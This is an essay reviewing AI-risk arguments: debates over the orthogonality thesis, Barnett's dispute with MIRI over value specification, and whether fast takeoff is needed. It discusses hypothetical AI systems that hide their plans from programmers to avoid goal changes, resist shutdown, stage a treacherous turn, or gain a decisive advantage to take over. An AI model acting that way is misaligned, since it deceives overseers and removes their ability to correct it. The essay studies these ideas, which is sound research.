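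In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, a page from about 2017, Yudkowsky distinguished a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form is that for any achievable goal, there is a possible mind that pursues it. The strong form is that such a mind needn't be twisted or inefficient. To explain the strong form, he imagined aliens who offer humans a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many paperclips, and according to the strong form, a machine that simply wanted paperclips could plan just as well. Despite its name, strong orthogonality is a different claim from the bold one. Yudkowsky added that orthogonality "says nothing about" whether human researchers would want to build such a machine or a nice one.

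The strong form is rather good news, since it implies that a machine with kind goals needn't be at a disadvantage either. Paul Christiano made nearly this point in the comments on Arbital. He thought readers who gave the thesis a 99% chance of being true were far too confident, but that if it was false, human values were more likely than paperclips to be impossible to build in as goals.

### What readers took the thesis to mean

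Cooper wrote the post after several similar conversations. In each, Cooper expressed doubt that AI was very dangerous, and an effective altruist answered with Bostrom's image of intelligence and motivation as perpendicular axes on a graph. This reply to a doubt that hostile AI is *likely* makes sense only if the graph shows what is likely.

To find out how common the confusion was, Cooper posted a poll asking what the orthogonality thesis implies about the relationship between intelligence and final goals. Of 16 respondents, 14 chose the option that there is no relationship, or only an extremely weak one. Someone then pointed out that people might have read "no relationship" as the cautious claim that neither strictly implies the other. Cooper ran a second poll with different wording, and 10 of its 13 respondents picked options about what is theoretically possible. But someone had commented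 early on that the "no statistical relationship" answer was clearly false, which presumably discouraged people from choosing it.

If the 16 respondents to the first poll were a random sample of readers, the true share who would choose the strong answer would be between about 62% and 98%, with 95% confidence. In the second poll, at most three of the 13 chose it, which gives a range of about 5% to 54%. These ranges don't overlap, so sampling chance is a poor explanation for the difference. The wording and the comment probably influenced many respondents, so their opinions may not have been very firm. The respondents also weren't a random sample, since they were whoever noticed a poll and chose to answer it. Cooper's own estimate is appropriately wide, at between 20% and 80% of the effective altruists who know the thesis understanding it in the strong way.

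So the polls are decent evidence that some readers came away with the bold claim. They can't show that Bostrom or anyone else made it, since readers can misread a careful paper, and these readers answered ten years after his came out. Nor do they show what the respondents expected from real AI, because Cooper asked what the thesis implies, and a person can answer that without believing the thesis.

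Reference pages may have added to the confusion. *Orthogonality thesis*, a wiki entry by the EA Forum user Pablo, first defines the thesis as the view that intelligence and motivation "are not mutually interdependent", and then as the view that an agent "could in principle" combine any level of intelligence with any motivation. Someone who stopped after the first sentence would have the strong reading. *What is the orthogonality thesis?*, an introductory answer, is much clearer. It explains that the thesis by itself implies that hostile superintelligence is possible, not that it is likely or that alignment is difficult. But the answer is undated, so it isn't evidence that newcomers had this explanation before critics asked for it.

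### Was anyone relying on it?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied to Cooper that the "real" thesis is the one Cooper calls the motte, and that nobody should conclude from it alone that alignment is hard. That conclusion requires other arguments, such as instrumental convergence or the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when somebody optimises for it. He reviewed the best-known popularisers and found that they all used such arguments. He couldn't recall meeting anyone who thought that orthogonality was *the* reason to worry about AI.

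Cooper answered that the post wasn't about experts. Most effective altruists aren't experts, and they decide where to donate, what to study and what to tell newcomers. Two readers then said that they had been confused themselves. One had believed until that day that orthogonality was the main reason researchers were concerned. The other had never noticed the difference between "no known law connects intelligence and motives" and "the correlation is close to zero", and said that the word "orthogonal" had suggested the second. Two comments don't prove much about how many people were confused, but they are some evidence against Byrnes, who had doubted that there were many.

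Byrnes roughly accepts that intelligence and goals have no statistical relationship across all possible intelligent programs. He thinks it much less probable that an AI built by human programmers will have a goal drawn at random, although he is pessimistic about the outcome. Both opinions are about probability, but the first concerns all possible programs and the second only those that people build. Cooper found it hard to make sense of a correlation among programs that nobody has written. Careful people can talk past each other when one says "there's no relationship" without specifying which programs they mean.

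The phrase "by default" has the same ambiguity. A commenter quoted a four-step argument that Yudkowsky had put to the economist Bryan Caplan. Its premises are orthogonality, instrumental convergence and the possibility of very rapid progress, and its conclusion is that AI "by default does things we regard as harmful" and so is a critical problem to solve. The commenter objected that this shows only that AI *might* be hostile, and compared it to Garfinkel's remark that cars could in principle have any goals, which tells us next to nothing about how cars will behave.

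Other people in the thread understood "by default" in at least two ways. One person took it to mean that an AI picked at random would probably be misaligned. Another took it to mean that AI would be misaligned if companies carried on as usual, without a special effort to prevent it. The first claim is easy to defend but has little to do with what will happen. The second is the one that should worry a government, and it needs evidence about how companies train and test their systems. Because the same phrase can express both claims, a person could defend one and be heard as asserting the other.

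The commenter who objected to Yudkowsky's four steps had also missed the next sentence, where Yudkowsky wrote that there were "further reasons" why the problem might be difficult. The commenter admitted this when someone supplied the sentence. The four steps alone don't show that alignment is hard, but Yudkowsky hadn't offered them as the whole case.

Another defence is that the cautious claim was never trivial, because people do deny it. Garfinkel told Lempel and colleagues that newspaper columnists often argue that a machine clever enough to turn everyone into paperclips would be clever enough to know better. Orthogonality is a good answer to that, but a complete one only for someone who thinks that a clever machine *must* be good. Many of the people who find AI unthreatening think that it will *probably* be good, and a possible exception doesn't refute them. *The orthogonality thesis is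 not obviously true*, an essay on the EA Forum, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who rejects what he calls the "practical version" of the thesis because it would mean that education can't make people morally better. Bostrom's version has no such consequence, because a brilliant, well-read murderer would still be possible even if education improved nearly everyone who got it.

### Garfinkel's criticism and the replies to it

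Garfinkel made much the same diagnosis two years before Cooper, without accusing anyone of evasion. He accepts that a machine could in principle pursue almost any goal very effectively, but he objects that the classic authors moved from such principles to forecasts without looking closely at how people make AI.

They often wrote, he told Lempel and colleagues, as if engineers would first create a very intelligent machine and then have to give it a goal before some deadline. In practice the two jobs are hard to separate. He described a team that trains a robot to clean houses by rewarding it whenever there is less dust. The robot learns to throw away dusty valuables and rip open the sofa cushions. No one would buy it, so the team has to find a better way of conveying what people want from a cleaner before it has a product. The robot's capability and behaviour therefore improve together. Just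 as aircraft engineering favours planes with closed windows, a process like this favours acceptable machines.

He also noted limits to this reassurance. A bad cleaning robot does obvious damage, but a bad city plan may look fine for decades, so developers could get an AI planner's goals nearly right, deploy it, and never notice the error. Someone malicious could keep a machine that everyone else would have scrapped. And researchers at MIRI and elsewhere had recently suggested that a trained system might behave well in training and then competently pursue a different goal in new surroundings. Each of these would support the "may" claim with the kind of argument he had found missing, one about how people develop AI.

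On the EA Forum, a reader replied that Garfinkel had been too hard on the old theses. The reader argued that any case for AI being dangerous needs both instrumental convergence and orthogonality, since there would be nothing to fear if intelligent machines had to be good. The reader thought early authors had a vague philosophical picture and later ones filled in the details, as happens in a young science. On this view, the only mistake was to treat the vague picture as the whole argument. Garfinkel agreed that both theses were correct as people usually state them, but he thought many presentations had wrongly treated them as nearly sufficient to show that the risk was high.

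So they disagree less than it first seems. The reader is right that the theory needs orthogonality. The case that it needs instrumental convergence is weaker, since a machine whose final goal was to hurt people would be dangerous without it. But a claim can be necessary to the theory without being enough to establish it. If donors in 2015 gave money because they thought the argument was finished, it doesn't help them much that somebody finished it later.

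A different critic answered the interview, which lasts more than two and a half hours, in an 80-minute video. He complained that people can't qualify their claims carefully when they talk, and that Garfinkel had given too few references for anyone to check his claims against the texts. The critic said that several of the arguments Garfinkel attacked don't appear in *Superintelligence* or in Yudkowsky's published debate with Hanson. Lempel, the interviewer, replied that Garfinkel had also written up parts of his case in documents linked from the episode's page. The critic had seen these documents but set them aside, and he promised to go back to them. Lempel admitted that most listeners would never open them.

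The complaint is partly fair, because a claim about what "classic presentations" said needs page numbers, and Garfinkel mostly gave impressions. But on instrumental convergence, he read out passages from Yudkowsky's essays and the MIRI talk, and an argument that isn't in Bostrom's book may still be in those.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel wrote that average opinion among effective altruists who care about the long-term future had become noticeably less gloomy since about 2017. He wasn't sure why, but he suspected that people had deferred to one another too much and had often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic the prominent figures were. If so, the followers held a bolder view than the leaders, and there are hints of this in Cooper's polls too.

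Another participant remembered the period differently, saying that hardly anyone they knew had changed their mind in a major way. In this account, the average view had moved because younger researchers had arrived who tended to agree with Christiano more than with MIRI. A third said that Garfinkel's account matched their own experience better. None of them had survey data. If the second participant was right, the field grew more moderate with few people abandoning their earlier views.

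### Who retreated?

To support a motte-and-bailey charge against a particular author, a critic has to show that the author made the bold claim and relied on it, later misrepresented the cautious claim as what he had always meant, and then went back to the bold one.

The charge fails against Bostrom's paper. He used one careless word, "independence", but his main statement includes "in principle" and a footnote rules out the practical reading. He published that footnote ten years before Cooper complained, so pointing to it today would be correcting a misreading. The charge might hold against his book, *Superintelligence*. One commenter on Cooper's post had taken the book to mean that a random AI would probably be misaligned, but Cooper couldn't remember whether Bostrom had made that stronger claim there, and nobody in the thread quoted a passage.

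Omohundro did make a bold claim, that the drives will appear unless somebody prevents them, and he kept defending it. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he still argued that a rational system "will" develop goals related to resources. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reduced the chess-robot argument to the claim that a player whose goal is good chess should try not to be turned off. He said that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this and that very smart people still disputed it "vociferously". This claim is much safer than his 2008 prediction because it describes what a chess player would have reason to do and leaves out whether engineers will build machines that reason this way. But he didn't claim that it was all he had ever meant. He used it to support his old conclusion that chess robots should be self-protective, so any fault lies in basing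 a forecast on a truism.

Cooper's other main piece of evidence is a paper by Stuart Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's, who wrote that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on what final goals an agent *could* have. Cooper thought the more natural reading was that all goals are about equally likely. Byrnes called that unfair, and he has the stronger case, because a constraint limits what is possible and Armstrong wrote "could". Cooper suspected as much, and said that neither Armstrong nor Bostrom had meant to mislead anyone.

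Yudkowsky is the hardest to judge. He has been close to certain that AI will end in disaster, so he holds something like the "will" claim, but he has also written the most explicit statement that orthogonality doesn't imply it. He would have been retreating if he had answered a challenge to his near-certainty by saying he only ever thought disaster was possible. Cooper doesn't quote him doing so, and in the exchange with Caplan, Yudkowsky started from what is possible and added reasons to expect the worst. Those reasons could be bad without his having been evasive.

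Miles and MacAskill put the bold claim in writing, and Cooper gives no evidence that either later disowned it. The effective altruists who answered Cooper's doubts with Bostrom's graph weren't retreating either. They used a claim that is easy to prove as though it proved a harder one. This is Kukla's "switcheroo", a word Cooper also happens to use for it. Cooper doesn't name them or quote them at length, so no one can check what they said. The two readers who admitted their mistake in the comments are easier to assess, because they said what they used to think and what had changed, and didn't pretend they had understood the thesis all along.

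## Did the theory say human values would be hard to specify?

An intelligent machine might be able to have almost any goal, but the classic authors doubted that its developers would manage to give it a good one, partly because human values are so complicated. By 2023, OpenAI's language model GPT-4 was giving sensible answers to moral questions, and it usually did what people meant even when they worded a request badly. Some critics concluded that the theory had failed. People at MIRI replied that they had never doubted that a machine could understand human values. They said the hard part had always been getting it to care about those values.

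Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, thought this reply left something out. In an October 2023 LessWrong post, *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he argued that MIRI had also expected it to be hard to put human values into a form that people could use.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett's argument depends on separating three problems:

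1. *Understanding.* An AI has to grasp what humans value.
2. *Specifying.* People need a function they can use, which takes an outcome and reports how good it is.
3. *Caring.* An AI has to pursue the outcomes that the function ranks highly.

An AI could understand human values without giving anyone a usable function that specifies them, because it might lie about what it knows or refuse to answer. A company could also have an excellent function but build a machine that ignores it. Obtaining the function is the value specification problem, which MIRI also called "value identification".

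The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand human values.
2. MIRI said that specifying those values would be hard, and that getting an AI to care about them would be hard too.
3. When people ask GPT-4 which outcomes are good and which are bad, it answers almost as well as an average person.
4. So specifying values has turned out easier than MIRI said, and MIRI should think alignment somewhat easier than it did.

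Barnett expected models to soon judge outcomes about as reliably as humans, and offered to bet against anyone who disagreed. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone had completely solved the specification problem. Step 2 is a historical claim, which readers can check against MIRI's writings.

### The burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a device that brings about whatever its user specifies. Your mother is in a burning building, so you wish for her to be further from its centre, and the device throws her out. You could add that she must survive, but then she might come out badly burned. Yudkowsky wrote that a complete description of the judgements you would make is finite but not small.

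Barnett reads this as a story about specifying values, in which a safe wish has to include all those judgements. He adds that ordinary people already make these judgements, so a function that makes them as well as an ordinary person does should be good enough.

Yudkowsky answered that the complexity matters because somebody has to get all of it into an AI's *preferences*. In May 2024 he added a note to the top of the old post, complaining that people cited it as proof that he had once expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the example was about the complexity of human values, not about an AI, and that this complexity affects how much a superintelligence's preferences would have to include.

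The note is right about understanding, but Barnett had never said otherwise. The device in the story does exactly what its user asks. Her problem is putting what she wants into words, not getting the device to care about her instructions. When Barnett objected in the comments, Yudkowsky said the post's lesson was that nobody can say what they want by listing precise physical conditions, which is a claim about specifying. Saying that the example has nothing to do with AI is also a little misleading. Rob Bensinger, a longtime MIRI employee, pointed out that Yudkowsky used it again in a 2011 paper, where he was explicitly discussing an agent's utility function.

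Even so, GPT-4 doesn't refute the post. Its developers trained it on human text and human feedback instead of writing a list of physical conditions for a good outcome, so they avoided the obstacle Yudkowsky described. Barnett more or less accepts this, since he says the complexity argument shows only that programmers can't write human values down and so machines must learn them.

### The genie that knows

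MIRI's defenders took a slogan from Bensinger's essay *The genie knows, but doesn't care* (2013), but its argument is closer to Barnett's reading than the slogan suggests. The essay replies to people who think a superintelligence would be clever enough to work out what its makers meant. It argues that programmers have to write the machine's goals at the beginning, when they understand human values poorly. By the time the machine understands those values well, it is already pursuing the goals they wrote. They can't simply tell it to become friendly once it knows what friendliness is, because they would have to write that instruction in code too, and "there's no ghost in the machine to know exactly what we mean".

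Barnett points out that this genie cares a great deal about the goals in its code but not about what the programmers intended. Bensinger agreed with this reading. He thought that in 2013 he would also have accepted that a young AI might understand your values without sharing them, but he didn't recall the essay making that point explicitly. Parts of the essay now struck him as false or confusing, including the idea that anyone could give an AI a handwritten utility function.

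That answer is candid, and given it, Barnett's reading of the essay is the better one. But the essay is weak evidence of what MIRI believed, because Bensinger posted it before he worked there.

### Smiles, heroin and a broom

In a 2016 talk, Yudkowsky used a fable to explain why we should expect alignment to be hard. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. At first it can do this only by making people happy. When it gets smarter, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin. The programmers say no and add a penalty for giving people drugs. The AI then thinks of making people's brains produce their own opiates, but realises that the programmers would change its goal if they found out, so it behaves reassuringly from then on.

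Barnett takes this as evidence that Yudkowsky considered a badly specified goal one of the main reasons alignment is hard. Bensinger replied that the AI in the fable speaks English and understands its programmers perfectly well. He thinks the lesson is that a goal that works when a weak machine pursues it can fail when a powerful one does, even if the goal is much more complicated than smiles.

Both readings fit the fable. The AI wants just what the programmers told it to want, so they did specify the goal badly. But the programmers have ordinary human values, and they already judge the AI's plans and correctly reject the heroin. They fail because the AI stops telling them its plans, so asking GPT-4 for a second opinion wouldn't have helped. Building GPT-4's judgements into the AI's goal from the start might have helped, and that is closer to what Barnett has in mind.

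Nate Soares's 2017 talk is better evidence for Barnett. Soares used the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go. The first difficulty, he said, was that Mickey's instructions left out other things he cares about. Suppose the broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. If the broom is 99% sure that the cauldron is full, its expected score is 0.99. Another bucket might make it 99.9% sure, which raises the expected score by 0.009. Flooding the room doesn't lower the score, because the score depends only on whether the cauldron is full.

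Soares then said that most of the critical work lay in designing a good process for learning values *and* in making sure that the machine's decision-making was correctly connected to the resulting objective. The first task is mainly about specifying values and the second about getting the machine to care about them, and he presented both as serious.

Bensinger, who had helped to write MIRI's main presentations of the cauldron example, said that they had meant it as a puzzle in the theory of rational agents, not a forecast. Nobody could write a formal description of a powerful agent that would fill a cauldron without serious side effects, even though the task sounds easy. MIRI hoped that the puzzle would annoy some mathematician into solving it. He also pointed to qualifications in the talk, such as a condition that the system is smart enough to recognise that being shut down would lower its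 score. He now preferred a different example because this one had caused so much confusion.

A commenter objected that nobody had called the task an allegory at the time. MIRI had seemed to believe that people didn't know how to direct a general AI to do simple everyday jobs, and the commenter thought GPT-4 was roughly a general AI.

Bensinger was there, and his account fits the talk's mathematics and its qualifications. Those qualifications also make the good behaviour of a 2023 chatbot weak evidence against the talk. But "pretty realistic" describes machines, so a listener who expected advanced AI to follow instructions too literally hadn't misunderstood the talk.

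### What the technical texts asked for

Barnett also quotes a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". Bensinger supplied the missing context that the paper is about engineers who look inside an AI, find the part of its model of a person that represents the person's preferences, and connect that part to the AI's own goals.

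The paper illustrates a related difficulty with an AI that is supposed to make diamonds. Its programmers identify carbon atoms in its model of the world and tie its goal to them. The AI then learns nuclear physics and replaces the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons. Its goal may no longer refer to anything, although it now understands diamonds better. Bensinger has the better reading, because someone who asks GPT-4 a moral question hasn't located GPT-4's representation of human preferences or tied any goal to it.

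MIRI's technical agenda, in the 2017 version that Barnett quotes, describes an AI that tries to cure cancer by kidnapping test subjects. It would not be enough for this AI to work out what its makers intended, just as people who know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction still use contraceptives. The agenda calls it "implausible if not impossible" to write out an operator's full intentions for a machine, even for simple tasks. But it then suggests that an agent might learn values from examples, as a program can learn to recognise cats in photographs even though nobody can write a rule that picks them out.

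So the agenda supports Barnett only on the difficulty of writing values by hand. It recommended learning them from data, and GPT-4 looks like a partial success for that approach. A critic could still say that MIRI expected the learning to be much harder than it was, but would need to cite another source for that prediction.

The best source is Arbital, whose three-sentence page on value identification defines the problem as "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and names the complexity of value as a central difficulty. Bensinger wasn't sure whether this meant pinpointing outcomes in the agent's beliefs or in its goals. Another Arbital page says more clearly that making a nice AI would be hard because niceness takes a lot of work to specify, not because machines are naturally hostile. In his 2013 list of five theses, Yudkowsky had similarly used the complexity of value to argue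 for a "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness".

A third page, on Arbital, describes the function itself. It says that ideally we would have a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns our true notion of value "in all its glory". The page says this would probably solve "the whole problem", but that by 2017 every formal proposal for something that would learn such a function had failed almost at once. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), MIRI wrote the page to persuade Stuart Russell's research group at Berkeley that its safety plan, an AI that would try to satisfy human preferences instead of its own, wouldn't work.

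Barnett assumes that Yudkowsky wrote the page and takes it as strong support for his argument. The page shows that MIRI wanted a function and didn't have one. But GPT-4 judges short verbal descriptions about as well as an ordinary person, which falls far short of true value in all its glory. Barnett replies that if the page really sets a standard above human judgement, that standard is higher than humanity needs to survive. Yudkowsky has said that he isn't asking for perfect goals, and that current methods aren't on course to achieve even an AI that doesn't kill everyone.

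Barnett is mostly right on the historical question. MIRI's authors said that specifying human values would be hard and used this to explain why alignment is hard. The texts are much less clear about whether a chatbot with ordinary human judgement would have counted as a solution.

### The replies from MIRI

Yudkowsky's main reply, in the discussion under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, was that he had never since 1996 thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans approve of. He considers it straightforward in theory to get something into an AI's predictions but hard to get it into the AI's preferences, and he wrote that MIRI "is always in every instance talking about" preferences. He compared GPT-4's moral knowledge to a smoother ball bearing for a perpetual motion machine. The machine might well need ball bearings, but better ones are no reason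 to expect that anyone can build it. He admitted that nobody at MIRI had foreseen GPT-4, and that their old explanations therefore weren't phrased to prevent misreading after its release.

Barnett complained that this reply addressed a claim he had explicitly rejected. He guessed that Yudkowsky was replying to a "stock character" who stood for many earlier critics. Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had conflated an AI that contains knowledge of human values with a function that people can use from outside. Barnett accepted this as a reasonable summary. But one critic of the post had read the relevant paragraphs several times and still thought the misunderstanding was forgivable. This critic could find no text in which MIRI had said it would be hard to build an AI with GPT-4's understanding and willingness to answer honestly.

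Soares first thought Barnett was talking about understanding, then apologised for making him repeat himself. He still only partly saw why GPT-4's answers were supposed to matter. He doesn't think ordinary humans can directly identify concepts that a superintelligence could safely pursue to the limit, so in his view matching an ordinary human isn't enough. As a test, he suggested training a model only on text from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should do. He didn't expect the next generation of models to propose anything like Yudkowsky's idea that such machines should do what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer.

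Soares also said that specifying values isn't all that hard if people can use *indirection*, which means directing a machine towards whatever careful humans would choose instead of describing the choice. He had usually told audiences that values are fragile because this was the first step most of them could follow, and indirection came later in the explanation. That is a reasonable way to teach, but anyone who heard only the first step would have thought the problem was harder than Soares believed it was.

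Bensinger's reply was the most useful because he went through Barnett's quotations one by one. He recalled that in 2014 MIRI had reluctantly chosen the name "value specification" for whatever part of the problem would remain once people could build an AI that reliably maximised diamonds. MIRI had considered this a smallish but nontrivial part of the whole. He admitted that the term was vague and had probably confused people. After Barnett explained which function he meant, Bensinger said he didn't think MIRI had ever considered it an important part of the problem.

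That is fair if he meant a chatbot that answers moral questions. But it is too dismissive of the second problem in general, because specifying beneficial goals was one of the main research topics in MIRI's 2014 agenda.

### Would a good function help?

One participant in the discussion of Barnett's post proposed that GPT-4 makes the specification very short, because programmers can now write code that queries GPT about what is good. Another answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also a short specification, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others disagreed with the comparison because a stranger on the phone knows little about the decision and thinks far too slowly to check every step, whereas developers could build a language model into the machine that makes the decision.

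A built-in judge would have to stay accurate even when a machine searches for its mistakes. Suppose a function scores 9,999 plans out of 10,000 correctly, but gives its highest score to the one it gets wrong, which is a bad plan. Someone who asks about a random plan will get a wrong answer once in 10,000 times, but a machine that picks the highest-scoring of the 10,000 plans will choose the bad one every time. This is why people at MIRI can agree that GPT-4 answers moral questions well and still think its answers would be a poor goal for a superintelligence.

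One commenter suspected the defenders of a motte-and-bailey. They claimed that extremely capable machines need a much higher standard than "pretty good", but they had illustrated this with an AI that didn't understand what you meant when you asked it to save your mother from a burning building. The complaint is partly fair, because the example makes the standard look easy to meet. But an example can exaggerate how stupid a mistake would be and still illustrate a correct point, that an optimiser will find whatever its instructions leave out.

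Another researcher in the thread argued that it doesn't help much if human values become easier to describe, because other goals do too. Suppose that each extra bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training will produce it. If human values take 1,000 bits and some bad goal takes 990, training is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times more likely to produce the bad goal. A model that knows more about the world might need only 30 bits for human values and 20 for the bad goal, but the bad goal would still be about a thousand times more likely.

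The numbers are mine, and nobody knows the real ones, or whether training favours short descriptions so strictly. The argument also depends on how much developers can change the odds. Bensinger thinks they have less control over preferences than over beliefs because reality "bites back" only against false beliefs. Bad reasoning habits will cause an AI to make mistakes in chemistry, economics and psychology, and training will correct those habits, but an AI can predict the weather without caring about people.

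In reply, a commenter pointed out that developers choose what an AI is penalised for. If half of its training consists of examples of doing the right thing, it will be penalised as much for bad conduct as for mistakes in chemistry. This answers Bensinger for behaviour that trainers can see and judge, but not for the fable about smiles, in which the AI behaves well for as long as anyone is checking.

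A further reply, apparently from Yudkowsky, called the central role of language models a small reason for hope, since people might be able to read some of a machine's thinking, but called the success of deep learning a much bigger reason for pessimism, because its workings are so opaque. He also thought that developers would first want to give a machine concepts such as "corrigibility", a willingness to accept correction. Humans don't have such values, he said, so the training data doesn't contain them. Someone objected that the training data does contain them, because people write about them. The objection works for understanding corrigibility but not for having it, since reading about a value doesn't make anyone hold it.

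### Did MIRI's defenders retreat?

Yudkowsky and Soares both said that specifying values would be hard, which meets the first condition for a motte-and-bailey charge. They also relied on the claim to explain to newcomers why alignment was difficult.

The third condition requires someone to present a more cautious claim as the original one. Yudkowsky's "always in every instance" comes close to meeting it, and Soares's 2017 talk, which describes two separate tasks, is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. But Yudkowsky doesn't divide the subject as Barnett does. He told Barnett that the distinction between specifying a goal and getting an AI to adopt it was invented by someone else years after the 2007 post. He treats getting the right content into an AI's preferences as one job that includes choosing the content. In that sense, his claim is true of nearly all the old texts, but it is unhelpful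 because it hides the possibility that one half of the job has become easier.

MIRI's defenders fell back on the claim that it is hard to make a machine care about human values, which is just as alarming as the claim that human values are hard to specify. The fallback claim is safer to assert mainly because it is harder to test. Anyone can ask a language model to rank outcomes, but people don't agree on what would show that it cares about human values. One participant asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and doesn't hold them. Another, who strongly supported MIRI's reading, thought that current models do care, and that the problem had always been to make powerful ones care robustly.

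A better complaint is that MIRI was slow to say which of its expectations had failed. Bensinger did acknowledge one in a comment that Barnett quotes, saying that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted that AI would handle language so well so early, before it could match humans in general science. He called this an update to some of their models, openly revising a forecast about timing. Barnett suspects that this mistake about timing explains the rest. If machines learn to understand English only just before they become superintelligent, nobody can use that understanding to help specify their goals. He found a 2010 comment in which Yudkowsky wrote "Well said" to a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English".

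Bensinger was baffled that anyone took this as evidence that Yudkowsky considered language a major part of alignment. He is right that it doesn't show that, but it does suggest that Yudkowsky expected little help from language-using machines.

Later reviewers of the post disagreed about who had behaved badly. One thought that nearly everyone in the field had changed their mind between 2007 and 2023, and that the replies were defensive and attacked Barnett for things he hadn't said. The same reviewer found Yudkowsky's note on the 2007 post implausible, and said that people in middle age easily forget their own changes of mind. Another, Seth Herd, called the post extremely important but "not well executed", and blamed Barnett's confrontational tone for the lack of progress.

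### Barnett by the same standard

A year later, Barnett restated one of his main ideas. He wrote that around 2015, people on LessWrong commonly believed that developers would give a general AI a specific goal, which the AI would follow rigidly to a disastrous extreme. Current language models instead usually follow instructions in the way the user intended.

His 2023 post made a different claim, about whether people could obtain a function that ranks outcomes, while the restatement is about how current models behave. He also replaced three named people at MIRI with a "common belief" in a community, which is harder to check because he cites nobody. The new claim is easier to defend, since anyone who uses a model can test it.

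But he told readers that the restatement was "not identical" to the post, and that it had been a mistake to argue in MIRI's terms. He also said he still believed the original, so the restatement is a change of emphasis rather than a retreat. The idea wasn't entirely new, because he had already stressed in the 2023 post that GPT-4 carries out the instructions people intend. He took some of the blame for the confusion, saying he had been careless with his language.

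The restatement doesn't fully support Barnett's conclusion. If current models follow instructions sensibly, that is good evidence against anyone who expected those models to behave like Mickey's broom. It is weaker evidence about superintelligent machines, which the old texts were mostly about. When a commenter pressed him for a plan, Barnett roughly agreed to one in which a future model judges outcomes and developers use its verdicts to train a more capable agent. He gave the general strategy a better than even chance of working, assuming that developers also find a way to make the agent adopt the goal. The commenter replied that this assumption sounded like the whole alignment problem.

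### Since 2023

Some people now go further than Barnett did. In a 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger jdp says that researchers have basically solved the problem Bostrom posed in 2014, getting an AI to take in human values and act on them before it becomes too powerful to correct. This claim covers getting an AI to care about human values as well as specifying them, at least for present systems. But jdp doesn't think this solves alignment. A judge with human abilities can't tell whether a superintelligence's plan is good or only looks good, so people would need a judge that is also superintelligent and still has human values. According to jdp, nobody knows how to extend human values that far or whether it is possible.

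Even for present systems, a model's good judgement wouldn't prove that it cares. Suppose an AI agent attacks a stranger's software project, but the same model, when asked separately, answers that such an attack would be harmful. People could use its answers to rank outcomes, so the second problem would look solved in that case, but the third would not, because the model didn't act on its correct answer.

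## Sudden takeoff and the change in the arguments for AI risk

In 2008 Yudkowsky predicted a fast takeoff, a sudden jump to AI far more capable than humans. In 2025 he said that his arguments don't depend on such a jump. By then many other people who feared AI had stopped expecting one, or never had. If the classic theory relied on the jump, critics can fairly ask why people still defend its conclusion without that premise.

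### What the jump was for

Tom Adamczewski did the work for *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019) at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre in Oxford. In his reading, the original argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relies on a jump in three ways to conclude that catastrophe is likely.

A jump in capability lets one AI gain a decisive advantage. If every new system is only slightly better than the last, the leader will have rivals almost as capable. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a 2018 review of the evidence, says that a decisive advantage "arguably" requires a large break in the trend.

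A jump also makes a treacherous turn more plausible. An AI that hides its goals must become good at hiding them before anyone catches it trying. If progress is gradual, people should first see machines that have bad goals but can't conceal them, or that lie badly. *Continuity assumptions*, a post on the EA Forum, calls these "proto-deceptive systems".

A sudden jump in capability also stops developers from learning by trial and error. Normally they could study the failures of weak systems before building strong ones. But if the first system with a serious fault is already strong enough to take over, they get no chance to correct it.

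Sammy Martin (2020), in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, quotes a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky wrote that a machine improving itself should either run out of improvements quickly or "go FOOM". Yudkowsky thought a middle course unlikely because the returns from each improvement would have to diminish at exactly the right rate. Bostrom's prediction is less clear. Martin reads the takeoff diagram in *Superintelligence* as showing that the *speed* of progress jumps when AI matches humans and again when it starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Predicting a sudden change of speed is a weaker claim than predicting that a machine will become superintelligent overnight.

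### Rapid progress without a jump

AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived in one step. In 2007, chess programs made a jump of a bit over five years. Jumps of more than about ten years seem to be rare in any technology, and the group had verified only around five such jumps.

Martin contrasts guns with nuclear weapons. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and they improved through many small inventions over centuries. A nuclear chain reaction doesn't happen until several breakthroughs are in place, so nobody could have built a slightly worse atomic bomb first. People who expect a jump think AI resembles the bomb. One of their arguments is that human brains differ only a little from those of other apes, yet humans took over the planet. AI Impacts answers that evolution wasn't selecting for science or engineering, so a designer who aimed at those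 skills could probably have produced something in between. The group found none of the arguments for a jump convincing, but it called the question open.

Even without a jump, rapid progress can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose one company is always three months ahead of its closest rival. If AI makes research 40 times faster at both companies, that three-month lead becomes equal to ten years of progress at today's pace, which is as large as the jumps that AI Impacts considers rare. Neither company has jumped, but the leader may now be able to do things that its rival can't stop. This helps to explain why Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, thought that some group or machine could take over the world without a step change in anything, although this seemed less likely to her.

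### What survives without it

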